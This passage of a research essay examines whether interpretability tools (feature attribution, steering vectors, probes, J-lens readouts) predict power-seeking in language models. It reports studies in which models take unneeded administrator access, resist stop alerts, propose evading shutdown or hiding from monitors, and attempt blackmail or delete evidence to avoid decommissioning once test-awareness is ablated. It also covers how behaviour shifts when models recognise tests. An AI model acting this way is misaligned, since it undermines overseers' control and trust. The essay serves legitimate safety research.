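Suppose a "power" feature is 3 units above its average and each unit lowers the loss on a reply by 0.2. Its attribution is 3 × 0.2, or 0.6. A feature that is 30 units above its average but has no effect on the loss would have an attribution of zero, and so would a feature with a large potential effect that is at its average. The formula therefore picks out concepts that are both active and used. It assumes that each unit has about the same effect all the way down to the average, which isn't always true.

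Dupre la Tour and Mossing applied this to a model that was sometimes misaligned. They collected 35 pairs of replies, one misaligned and one aligned, and took the difference in each feature's attribution between the two. Both replies in a pair answered the same prompt, so its topic largely cancelled out. They then steered with the 100 features that had the largest differences and with the 100 whose activation had changed most. The first set contained more features that changed the rate of misalignment, and the set's average effect was larger. They also compared both sets with the typical effects of random features.

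They repeated the test with 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have. The same feature ranked first in both tests. Steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and the unwanted endorsements by 40%, more than any other feature they tried. Yet it activates on long political arguments and heated public commentary, and the words closest to its direction include "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable". They named it the "provocative" feature.

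An auditor who searched the feature labels for misalignment or flattery would probably have missed one about political commentary. If power-seeking works similarly, the features that lead an agent to take another team's permissions might have labels unrelated to power, and the feature with "power" in its label might contribute very little.

### A vector for power-seeking

One small experiment by an independent researcher deals with power-seeking directly. He fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model with 64 layers, on 6,000 examples in which a Machiavellian character gives workplace advice. A second language model filtered out openly malicious examples. He changed only layers 41 and 53, because other researchers had found that similar traits responded best to steering about 70% of the way through a model.

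Another language model then graded the fine-tuned model's answers from 1 to 100, once for covert power-seeking and once for open misalignment. The questions covered five subjects, including running a gaming guild, allocating scarce resources and responding to a threat of shutdown. The answers averaged 54 for power-seeking and 46 for misalignment. The researcher concludes that the two are distinct traits. That may be right, but an eight-point gap between two scores from the same judge is modest support.

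To get a direction for power-seeking, he took questions about organisational planning and had the original and the fine-tuned model each answer them. He averaged each model's activations over its own answers and subtracted:

$$v_{\text{power}} = \mu_{\text{fine-tuned}} - \mu_{\text{base}}$$

He then added this vector to the original model at both layers. At $\alpha = 1$, the model behaved almost exactly as before. At $\alpha = 3$ and $\alpha = 5$, the power-seeking scores rose sharply on several subjects. When asked at $\alpha = 5$ whether someone could go scuba diving without training, the model advised against it but added that "under my influence" the person could be persuaded to try. Many answers at this strength mixed a public-spirited tone with a manipulative one.

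Setting $\alpha = 1$ adds the full average difference between the two models' activations, but this had only a weak effect. If this difference were what made the fine-tuned model seek power, adding it once should have had a clear effect. Fine-tuning may change the activations differently on different questions, so that the average loses most of the change. The vector had a clear effect only at several times its strength in the fine-tuned model. The experiment therefore shows that a strong push in this direction can produce talk of control, but leaves open whether the direction accounts for the fine-tuned model's behaviour.

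The vector probably also captures the topic of the answers. The researcher recorded each model's activations while it read its own answers, and the fine-tuned model's answers were about alliances, influence and making oneself indispensable. Two identical models would also have produced different activations if one had read those answers and the other bland ones. Having both models read the same answers would remove this problem.

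The judge adds to the difficulty because it graded the model's text, and steering may have changed only what the model wrote about, as it did with the cake trace.

The write-up reports no comparison with random vectors of the same length. This control would show how much of the rise in the scores came from disturbing the model. It wouldn't overturn the result, because a random vector would be unlikely to make the model write fluently about dominance. A more informative control would be a vector built from answers that discuss power without seeking it, such as a historian's account of Machiavelli. If that vector raised the scores by as much, the original would seem to represent the topic of power rather than power-seeking. The best measure of success would be an action, such as whether the steered model gives itself access that its task doesn't require.

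### Exploitation without deception

Berg and Lulla (2026), in *Exploitation Without Deception*, looked for SAE features in Llama 3.3 70B related to the "Dark Triad" of personality traits (Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy). They had the model respond to each of 140 questionnaire items about these traits as both a manipulative character and a kind one. They then picked the three features that best distinguished the manipulative responses from the kind ones. These features had labels about manipulation and control, disregard for society's expectations, and acting without consequences.

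For comparison, they also picked three features by searching the labels for words such as "Machiavellian" and "narcissistic". The two sets had no features in common. The researchers steered with both sets at the same strength, and in a further condition they simply instructed the model to be Machiavellian:

| Condition | Dark choices in 12 scenarios (scale of 1 to 5) | Dark traits the model attributes to itself (scale of 1 to 5) |
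|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.38 | 2.56 |
| Features from the contrast | 2.15 | 3.31 |
| Features from the label search | 1.33 | 2.96 |
| Instruction to be Machiavellian | 4.83 | 4.66 |

Steering with the features from the contrast made the model more willing to exploit people. Its scores for reporting a colleague's error for its own advantage and for claiming credit for a team's work both rose from 2 to 4. But its scores stayed at the minimum of 1 in both deception scenarios, which involved letting a colleague take the blame and hiding a fault from a car buyer.

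Berg and Lulla also used a game in which the model sends a message to a trusting partner and can lie to improve its own payoff. Neither steering nor the instruction to be Machiavellian had any effect on the game. The instruction changed nearly everything else they measured, so the game may not be sensitive enough to detect a change. When the researchers let the model explain its choices, it claimed a strategic advantage even where its payoff was the same either way.

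The two deception scenarios are better evidence because their scores can change. An average of 4.83 over 12 scenarios is 58 of a possible 60 points, so the instruction must have raised the two deception scores to a combined total of at least 8 out of 10. The features didn't change those scores at all. However, there are only two of these scenarios, and the model answered each with a single digit, so "behaviour" here means a stated choice.

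Some of the other results look like the effect of steering disturbing the model in general. When Berg and Lulla steered with the features from the contrast, the share of moral dilemmas in which the model endorsed harm for little benefit rose from 20% to 48%, but it also rose to 40% when they steered in the opposite direction. Steering with random features would be the natural control, but they report no such test.

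OpenAI found a similar pattern in GPT-4o. Steering the model with the toxic persona feature raised its scores for sabotaging oversight and inventing facts, but not for deceiving users about its use of tools. A separate feature, which fires on conversations where one character lies to another, did raise the deception score. Berg and Lulla suggest that safety training may have protected honesty specifically. A simpler possibility is that none of their three features had much to do with lying.

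If taking advantage of people and deceiving them depend on different features, then evidence about deception can't simply be used as evidence about power. An agent could openly give itself more access and tell anyone who asked, and a deception probe might detect nothing. A study that found deception features inactive on ordinary prompts would not have examined the features behind that behaviour.

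### Labels and probes that fail causal tests

The features Berg and Lulla found by searching labels made the model describe itself as darker but did not change its choices in the scenarios. A company that picked a "power-seeking" feature by its label and steered against it might likewise get a model that sounded more modest but took just as many permissions.

A feature's label can also be right at one steering strength and wrong at another. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's disclaimer feature fires on text in which an AI points out that it is only an AI. Qwen did this in 87.5% of its replies to questions about its identity. If the label described what the feature does, pushing the feature up should have produced more disclaimers, but at the strongest setting there were none. At half that strength, the model replied in the voice of a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of these replies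 were fully coherent. Gemma 2 2B switched more cleanly, to speaking as "we", when the researchers pushed a disclaimer feature down.

Better feature labels are also only weakly related to better steering. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 SAEs on three small models. They scored each SAE on how well a language model could use descriptions of its features to predict which texts would activate them, and on how well its features worked for steering. The two rankings agreed only weakly, with a Kendall coefficient of 0.30. This means that in a random pair of the SAEs, the one with more predictable features was also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When the researchers kept only the features with the largest effects on the next token, the relationship disappeared. These figures compare whole SAEs,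 so they don't rule out that a particular label is accurate.

Probes have a similar problem, which Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined one feature at a time. They told Gemma 2 9B to answer factual questions deceptively and used a probe that separates true statements from false ones almost perfectly. A probe's reading is roughly a sum over SAE features:

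$$w \cdot h \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w \cdot d_i)$$

Here $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $d_i$ is its direction. The researchers ranked the features by the size of $w \cdot d_i$, which measures how closely a feature's direction matches the probe's. They made a second ranking by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each feature. Only 12 of the top 100 features appeared on both lists. They then ablated sets of 16 features and recorded how often the model changed its answer and how much the probe's reading moved:

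| Features ablated | Answers that changed | Relative change in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen for closeness to the probe and for strength on these prompts | 17.6% | 40% |
| High on both lists | 12.1% | 5% |
| Closest to the probe's direction | 6.1% | 16% |
| Most sensitive for the answer | 5.4% | 6% |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.2% |

Removing the features closest to the probe changed its reading three times as much as removing the features on both lists, but changed half as many answers. Much of what a probe picks up can therefore contribute little to behaviour. Still, when Tiwari and colleagues removed the probe's entire direction, 18.1% of the answers changed. Direction alone was a poor guide to a feature's importance because it ignored how strongly the feature was active. Removing only 16 features, chosen by both direction and strength of activation, had nearly the full effect.

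The model always answered "True" or "False", which was the only coherence the researchers required. The changes didn't make it more honest. In a run of 800 statements with the features on both lists removed, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only four changed the other way, and the share of correct answers fell from 40% to 33%. Removing features of a truth probe made the model say "False" more often, so even a feature that clearly affects the output can do something other than what the probe's name suggests.

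### Concepts that training put there

Researchers can also choose the concepts, train a model to represent them, and check whether its behaviour changes to match. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* did this with counterfactual reflection training, which assumes that a model reasons with representations of things it might say later. If so, changing what the model would say in a situation should change how it reasons there, even if the model never says it.

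Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles when someone interrupted it during a task and asked it to reflect. The training didn't include examples of better conduct on the tasks, but the model behaved measurably better on them even when nobody interrupted it. Words such as "ethical", "honest" and "integrity" had become prominent in the Jacobian lens readout during these tasks. Ablating the representations of these words removed most of the improvement.

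This experiment meets several of the objections to the others. The concepts were active in ordinary runs of the tasks, at the strength that training had given them. Removing them undid a specific change that the researchers had measured beforehand, which is harder to explain as a loss of ability than a general drop in performance would be. A loss of ability could still explain it, because behaving well can take more reasoning than behaving badly. Suppressing the whole J-space leaves a model fluent but makes complex reasoning harder, so fluent text alone wouldn't prove that an ablation had been precise. Ablating other concepts in the J-space can also make behaviour worse, as happened with some models' representations of being in a test.

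The experiment concerned ethical principles that researchers had planted, so it doesn't establish that a "power" concept found in a production model affects that model's behaviour. Its results are consistent with those of Tice and colleagues, since the ethical concepts came from training text and influenced the model's behaviour.

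## Whether activation predicts what the model will do

A concept's activation can affect what a model writes and still be a poor predictor of what the model will do in a different situation. If "power" is active while a server agent corrects spelling, an engineer deciding whether to give the agent wider access needs to know whether it is more likely than other agents to take permissions it doesn't need when it gets the chance. To find out, researchers would have to measure activation on one set of prompts and behavior on another. For power-seeking, they have mostly measured only behavior.

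### How often agents take more than they need

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) is the benchmark most like the full-disk example. It tested seven commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, by giving each control of a sandboxed Linux machine and ten administration tasks to work through in a single conversation. An agent could finish these tasks without extra power, but extra power might seem useful. For example, an agent that has to create an account for reading log files might also give itself passwordless administrator rights. In half the runs, the system prompt threatened to terminate the agent if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests. In half, it warned that someone would review the agent's approach for shortcuts.

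Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged each agent's commands and stated reasoning. It flagged power-seeking in 51 of 2,800 tasks, or 1.82%. Human reviewers upheld 40 of the 51 flags. They checked only a sample of the 2,749 unflagged tasks, agreed with the judge on every task in it, and assumed the rest contained no power-seeking either. The threat made no clear difference. Of the 700 tasks in each condition, the judge flagged 14 with neither addition to the prompt, 7 with the threat alone, 15 with the warning alone and 15 with both.

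The researchers tested whether the judge could recognise power-seeking by telling Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire privileges, widen the scope of its work and carry on despite termination signals. The judge flagged all 40 of these runs, so the low rate isn't due to a judge that never flags anything. But an agent ordered to seize control is much easier to catch than one that quietly keeps access it doesn't need. The researchers had also tuned the judge not to flag unneeded use of sudo, which runs commands with administrator rights, where this was standard practice.

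The corrected rates imply that about 22 of the 40 upheld cases came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which often started the next task in the queue before anyone had assigned it. Azarm and colleagues attribute some of the model's flagged behaviour to hallucination. No other model's rate exceeded about 1.5%. The rate also rose with difficulty, from 1.0% of tasks that took up to five turns to 8.7% of tasks that took 16 to 20. An agent seems more likely to seek extra access when it is stuck, and several of the incidents in Anthropic's transcripts also began that way.

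These figures depend heavily on what counts as power-seeking. Azarm and colleagues also sent the agents a security alert telling them to abandon their task. The alert included a code that the system prompt had given the agents. Opus 4.6 rejected 60% to 70% of these alerts, arguing that they were a trick because they arrived as user messages. GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs. The researchers scored these refusals as resistance to changing goals, not as power-seeking, although their definition of power-seeking includes resisting termination. Counting the refusals as power-seeking would raise the rates for these two models many times over.

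But a human administrator might also ignore a stop order from an unexpected sender. Reading activations could help explain the model's refusal. If "fake" and "injection" were prominent when the alert arrived, as they were when Opus 4.5 read an auditor's planted search results, the model probably took the alert for an attack. The refusal would be harder to excuse if "shutdown" and "survival" were prominent instead.

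### One model, two very different rates

InstrumentalEval contains 76 written scenarios about matters such as evading shutdown, copying oneself and hiding from monitors. The tested model only writes a response, and a second model judges whether the response contains such strategies. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) added one of two short endings to every scenario. The first was an instruction to put the model's objective first and preserve its ability to act. The second required transparency and compliance with overrides, and prohibited deception, resisting shutdown and self-replication. For an instruction-trained Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, the judge found instrumental strategies in 81.69% of responses with the first ending and 2.82% with the second.

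The first ending is close to an instruction to show the behaviour, so instruction-following probably explains much of the difference. The rate for the base version, which had no training in following instructions, fell less, from 60.00% to 25.35%. Hoscilowicz reports no rate without either ending, so the figures don't show how the model behaves by default.

A shift of 79 percentage points means that any claim about the model's disposition to seek power has to specify the wording of the prompt as well as the situation, though it doesn't prove that the model lacks such a disposition. Hoscilowicz tested four Qwen3 versions with assistant training and found that their rates differed by at most ten points when the ending was the same, while changing the ending moved each model's rate by 68 to 79 points. If an activation on benign prompts revealed a fixed property of these models, that property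 could explain only a small part of the variation in what they wrote.

A standing disposition should be worrying only if it is at least partly independent of the user's latest request. It might persist when an instruction forbids it, or appear when nothing invites it. The 2.82% is therefore more interesting than the 81.69%, although it amounts to about two responses in a benchmark this small.

In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) gave the same 76 scenarios to 16 versions of the open model OLMo-3-7B-Think, which its developers had released from successive stages of training. After supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, 25.0% of its responses contained instrumental reasoning. The rate rose to 38.2% after preference training, and to 46.1% at step 200 of reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program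 can check. By the end of training it had fallen to 11.8%.

The height of the peak is doubtful. At step 200, a second judge agreed with the first on only 55% of responses. If two judges each said yes to 46% of responses at random, they would agree on

$$0.46^2 + 0.54^2 \approx 0.50$$

or about half. At the final version, they agreed on 88%.

The drop between the first and last versions is better supported. Thirteen scenarios drew instrumental reasoning from the first version but not the last, and three did the reverse. The paper's abstract and main text report different p-values, but all are below 0.05. However, the researchers cut off every response at 1,024 tokens, so if later versions reason at greater length, some of their responses may have ended before they reached a plan.

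Alparslan and colleagues point out that a high score doesn't establish that a model has an internal goal, which they say would require looking inside it. The results still make it hard to attribute one lasting level of power-seeking to a model, because the same model family's score went from about a quarter to nearly half and then to an eighth on identical prompts within one course of training.

### Predicting a reply from the prompt

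Researchers have compared activations with later behaviour for traits other than power-seeking. In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions for traits such as malice, flattery and inventing facts. They build each vector by subtracting averages, as for a simple probe. Before the model writes anything, they measure how far the activation at the last token of the prompt extends along the vector. Across prompts that range from discouraging a trait to encouraging it, this projection correlates strongly with how much of the trait the reply shows.

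Most of that correlation comes from differences between types of prompt, and it is weaker among prompts of the same type. Suppose ten prompts forbid flattery, and all have a projection near 1 and a flattery score near 5 out of 100. Ten others demand flattery, with projections near 6 and scores near 80. The correlation across all twenty would be almost perfect even if projection and flattery were unrelated within each group. A monitor would only be detecting which instruction the model received, which anyone could read in the prompt. Benign prompts contain no such instruction, so the weaker correlation within a type better indicates how a power vector would perform on them.

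The most demanding test of this kind concerns evaluation awareness. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe someone is testing them. Further training taught the model to keep using the symbol but stop discussing tests in its reasoning. The symbol gave the researchers a visible label for each reply, which is usually missing, and they could try to predict it from earlier activations.

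They tried ten linear probes, 22 ways of scoring words in the J-lens readout, and an activation oracle, all built on the original model. The J-lens scores used groups of words about evaluation and about deployment (real use). The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen reply with the symbol had a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is guessing. The researchers took these readings just before the model began to reason:

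| Prompts | Best probe | Best J-lens score | Best oracle question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations with real users | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Reasoning puzzles | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| EvalAwareBench, a benchmark for evaluation awareness | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| A second set for evaluation awareness | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Median of the four | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

Donnelly and colleagues conclude that none of the methods recovers the label reliably. Even these figures are somewhat too high, because each column shows the method that did best on these same prompts. The puzzle prompts also began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicted the symbol with a score of 0.97, better than any method in the table. A researcher who didn't know this could easily have thought a method was detecting the model's beliefs when it was only detecting the first word.

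Steering along one probe's direction had a large effect on the model's behaviour, but the probe did not predict that behaviour. On conversations with real users, steering towards evaluation raised the share of replies with the symbol from 14.8% to 37.5%, and steering towards deployment lowered it to 0.9%. As a predictor on the same kind of conversation, the probe scored 0.48, presumably because ordinary differences between prompts lay along other directions. Earlier experiments had found the opposite pattern, with probes that could read a concept well but had little effect on behaviour.

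The choice of symbol may explain some of the failure. The model produced it on 99.7% of the questions in one multiple-choice exam but on only 5.0% of the requests in a benchmark of harmful prompts. It was responding to prompts that looked like test questions, and hardly at all to suspicions about the user's intent. A J-lens score could therefore detect such suspicions accurately and still fail to predict the symbol. The tools also came from the original model, and the training that produced the model organism may have changed how it represents tests.

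Two tools that read the same model's activations can agree with each other without either predicting what the model does. In *Verbalizable Representions Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues built a score from two J-lens words, "fictional" and "simulation". On Claude Opus 4.6, the score separated positions that natural language autoencoders had flagged for evaluation awareness from those they hadn't, with a value of 0.85. For power-seeking, even a study of agreement between tools seems to be missing.

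### "Leverage", "murder" and no blackmail

A disposition can also fail to show in behaviour because something else blocks it, as when packing keeps a fragile glass from breaking. The clearest possible example of such a masked disposition comes from the test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 plays an email assistant, and an executive who is having a secret affair is about to decommission it.

As the model read the emails, words about leverage and survival appeared in the J-lens readout. The readout then became darker, with "destruction" and "death" appearing when a timestamp showed that the decommissioning was near. At the last position before the model's turn, it included "leverage", "threatening", "assassination", "murder" and "solution". Gurnee and colleagues interpret this sequence as the model identifying an opportunity, seeing the shutdown as a threat and considering coercion. Yet the model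 never attempted blackmail in 180 runs across six versions of the scenario, so predicting blackmail from these words would have been wrong every time.

Since the readout had also included "fake" and "fictional", the researchers wanted to know whether recognising the fiction was holding the model back. They drew up a list of 28 words and word fragments about artificiality, including "scenario", "simulation" and "mock". They then removed the corresponding directions from the workspace layers at every token, and ran each version of the scenario 30 times:

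| | Unaltered model | With the artificiality words removed |
|---|---|---|
| States in its reasoning that the situation is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs |

In most of the altered runs, the model still declined on ethical grounds to use blackmail. In the other 13, it treated the shutdown as real and concluded that blackmail was its only workable option.

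The researchers took the last reading before the model had written anything, so that reading is the same for all 30 runs of a given prompt. A measurement at that point can't identify which runs will end in blackmail and can, at best, predict how often they do. To predict the outcome of a particular run, a monitor would have to read activations while the model reasons, and by then the written reasoning may already reveal the plan.

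An ablation can create a tendency instead of uncovering one, just as liquid nitrogen makes a rubber ball brittle. The words that Gurnee and colleagues removed concern artificiality, not crime or ethics, and the altered model gave reasons that fit a belief that the threat was real. This suggests that the ablation uncovered an existing tendency.

However, "fake", "sham" and the fragment "fals" can describe a lie as well as a fictional scenario. For example, "fake" was prominent in Opus 4.6 while it fabricated a bug. Removing these directions might make a model less able to represent a plan as dishonest, which could weaken a reason for rejecting it. Removing 28 directions at every token might also disturb the model's judgment more generally. Gurnee and colleagues' comparison of the altered and unaltered models cannot exclude either possibility. Removing 28 unrelated words would be a useful further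 comparison.

Anthropic had already run similar tests on the same model, with a control of this sort, for the system card it published in September 2025. Its researchers picked 14 directions that might represent evaluation awareness. Ten were SAE features with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content", and four came from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as one announcing a fictional scenario and one announcing a real one. They steered against each direction in turn. The effect varied a lot between sets of scenarios:

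| Scenarios | Unaltered model says it is a test | Unaltered model misbehaves | Model misbehaves under steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 that offer a chance to misbehave for the model's own benefit | Over 80% | Never | At most 8% to 9%, and never with some directions |
| 50 about sabotaging research | 100% | Never | A few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | Never | Never |

Steering against ten random SAE features at the same strength reduced talk of tests less and produced no misbehaviour in the first set, so disturbing the model doesn't alone explain the misbehaviour. Anthropic acknowledges that a direction might still combine evaluation awareness with ethical conduct, but considers this less likely because the contrasting prompts don't mention good or bad behaviour. It concludes that the model's good behaviour depends partly on recognising tests.

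One steered run suggests that steering can also change how the model thinks. The model played an assistant that had leaked company techniques to students, and an upcoming scan was likely to expose the leak. Without steering, it refused to delete the evidence and didn't mention a test. With steering, it did its routine work and then deleted the files without discussing whether it should. Anthropic notes that this silence is unusual when the model misbehaves without steering. The model may have slipped into taking every available action, or the steering may have damaged its reasoning, and either would be quite different from discovering a hidden wish to survive.

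The researchers also steered the model during long simulated audits. It misbehaved more, but by going along with harmful instructions and leading scenarios rather than by pursuing its own goals unprompted. If evaluation awareness was masking anything in those audits, it was closer to excessive compliance than to a drive for power.

I think Sonnet 4.5 would likely behave worse in some of these scenarios if it believed they were real, because the results from two methods and a random control all support that conclusion. The 7% rate is much less certain. It could be too low if a more automatic kind of evaluation awareness survives the ablation and keeps restraining the model, a possibility raised in the essay *No Space Like J Space*, or too high if the ablation also weakened the model's judgment.

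Masking makes it harder to tell from tests whether activation predicts what a model does in ordinary use. Gurnee and colleagues compared 16 sets of evaluations in Opus 4.6, and the blackmail test had one of the highest J-lens scores for evaluation awareness, well above real conversations and coding sessions. A model could therefore have strong "survival" activations and still behave perfectly in the tests where recognising the test affects its behaviour most.

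### An experiment that would link activation to conduct

The missing experiment would measure how strongly a power concept activates on benign prompts, and test whether that predicts what the model does in separate situations that offer power. It would have to compare different models, unlike the four-cell test with the settings file, which compares prompts within one model. This is because each model has only one average activation on a fixed set of benign prompts, no matter how many prompts are in the set.

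The nearest precedent is OpenAI's toxic persona feature, which separated misaligned models from aligned ones, but OpenAI had chosen the feature using models of the same kind. In a fair test, researchers would fix the feature, the tokens and the threshold beforehand, then apply them to models they hadn't used to make those choices.

For each model $i$, let $a_i$ be the share of benign prompts on which the power feature fires, minus the average share for features with dull labels that fire about as often on general text. Let $b_i$ be the share of separate tasks in which the model takes access or control that it doesn't need. Let $c_i$ be its rate of misbehaviour in the ordinary tests that a company would run anyway. The simplest version of the analysis fits

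$$b_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 a_i + \beta_2 c_i + \varepsilon_i$$

where $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever the other terms fail to explain. If $\beta_1$ is clearly above zero, activation on benign prompts adds something to what ordinary tests already reveal. If it is near zero once $c_i$ is included, a company could skip the activations and rely on the tests, even if activation and conduct are correlated.

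The OLMo-3 checkpoints would be a good place to start because they share the same pretraining, so associations from pretraining text alone can't explain why a power concept is more active in one than in another. If the concept's activation on recipes and arithmetic rose and fell with the rate on InstrumentalEval, that would be the first direct support for the disposition view on something close to power-seeking. But successive checkpoints resemble one another, so 16 of them provide much less evidence than 16 independently trained models. Researchers would need to add models with different training, including some trained on a lot of text about power without becoming more inclined to seek it.

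They would also need a measurement that means the same thing in every model. Training a separate SAE on each model would yield different features, while an SAE or probe trained on a common ancestor may transfer badly to the models descended from it, as may have happened with the tools that Donnelly and colleagues built on their original model. They could check this by steering each model with the direction and testing whether it still affects how much access the model takes.

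Tasks that measure behavior should resemble those in SysAdmin, where the agent runs real commands, because choosing between described actions is weaker evidence. Researchers should write each task in several wordings that neither invite nor forbid taking extra access, then average the results across wordings. Otherwise, a chance difference in wording could obscure the differences between models, as the two endings did for Qwen3.

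Low rates make the experiment expensive. Suppose one model takes unneeded access in 1% of tasks and another in 3%. To detect that difference 80% of the time, with the usual 5% risk of a false positive, each model needs about

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.01 \times 0.99 + 0.03 \times 0.97)}{(0.03 - 0.01)^2} \approx 760$$

independent tasks. SysAdmin had 400 per model, and they were not independent, because ten of them shared each conversation.

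Even if activation on benign prompts didn't predict a model's behavior, activation during the tasks might. For example, a power feature might activate more strongly shortly before an agent took extra access than in runs of the same task where it didn't. A monitor could use that signal, but it wouldn't help an engineer decide in advance which model to trust. If the feature predicted behavior in neither setting, the topical reading would become much more plausible for that feature.

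A null result could also occur because some models recognised the test, which masked the tendency. Rewriting the tasks to look more like real use would reduce this problem but not remove it. When Gurnee and colleagues scored such rewrites in Opus 4.6, average evaluation awareness fell on all 11 sets of evaluations, and the fall was statistically significant on eight. Researchers could therefore repeat the tasks while steering against evaluation awareness, and again while steering against random features as a control. If models with more active power concepts took more access only when steered against evaluation awareness, this would suggest that their activations had predicted a tendency masked in the original tests.
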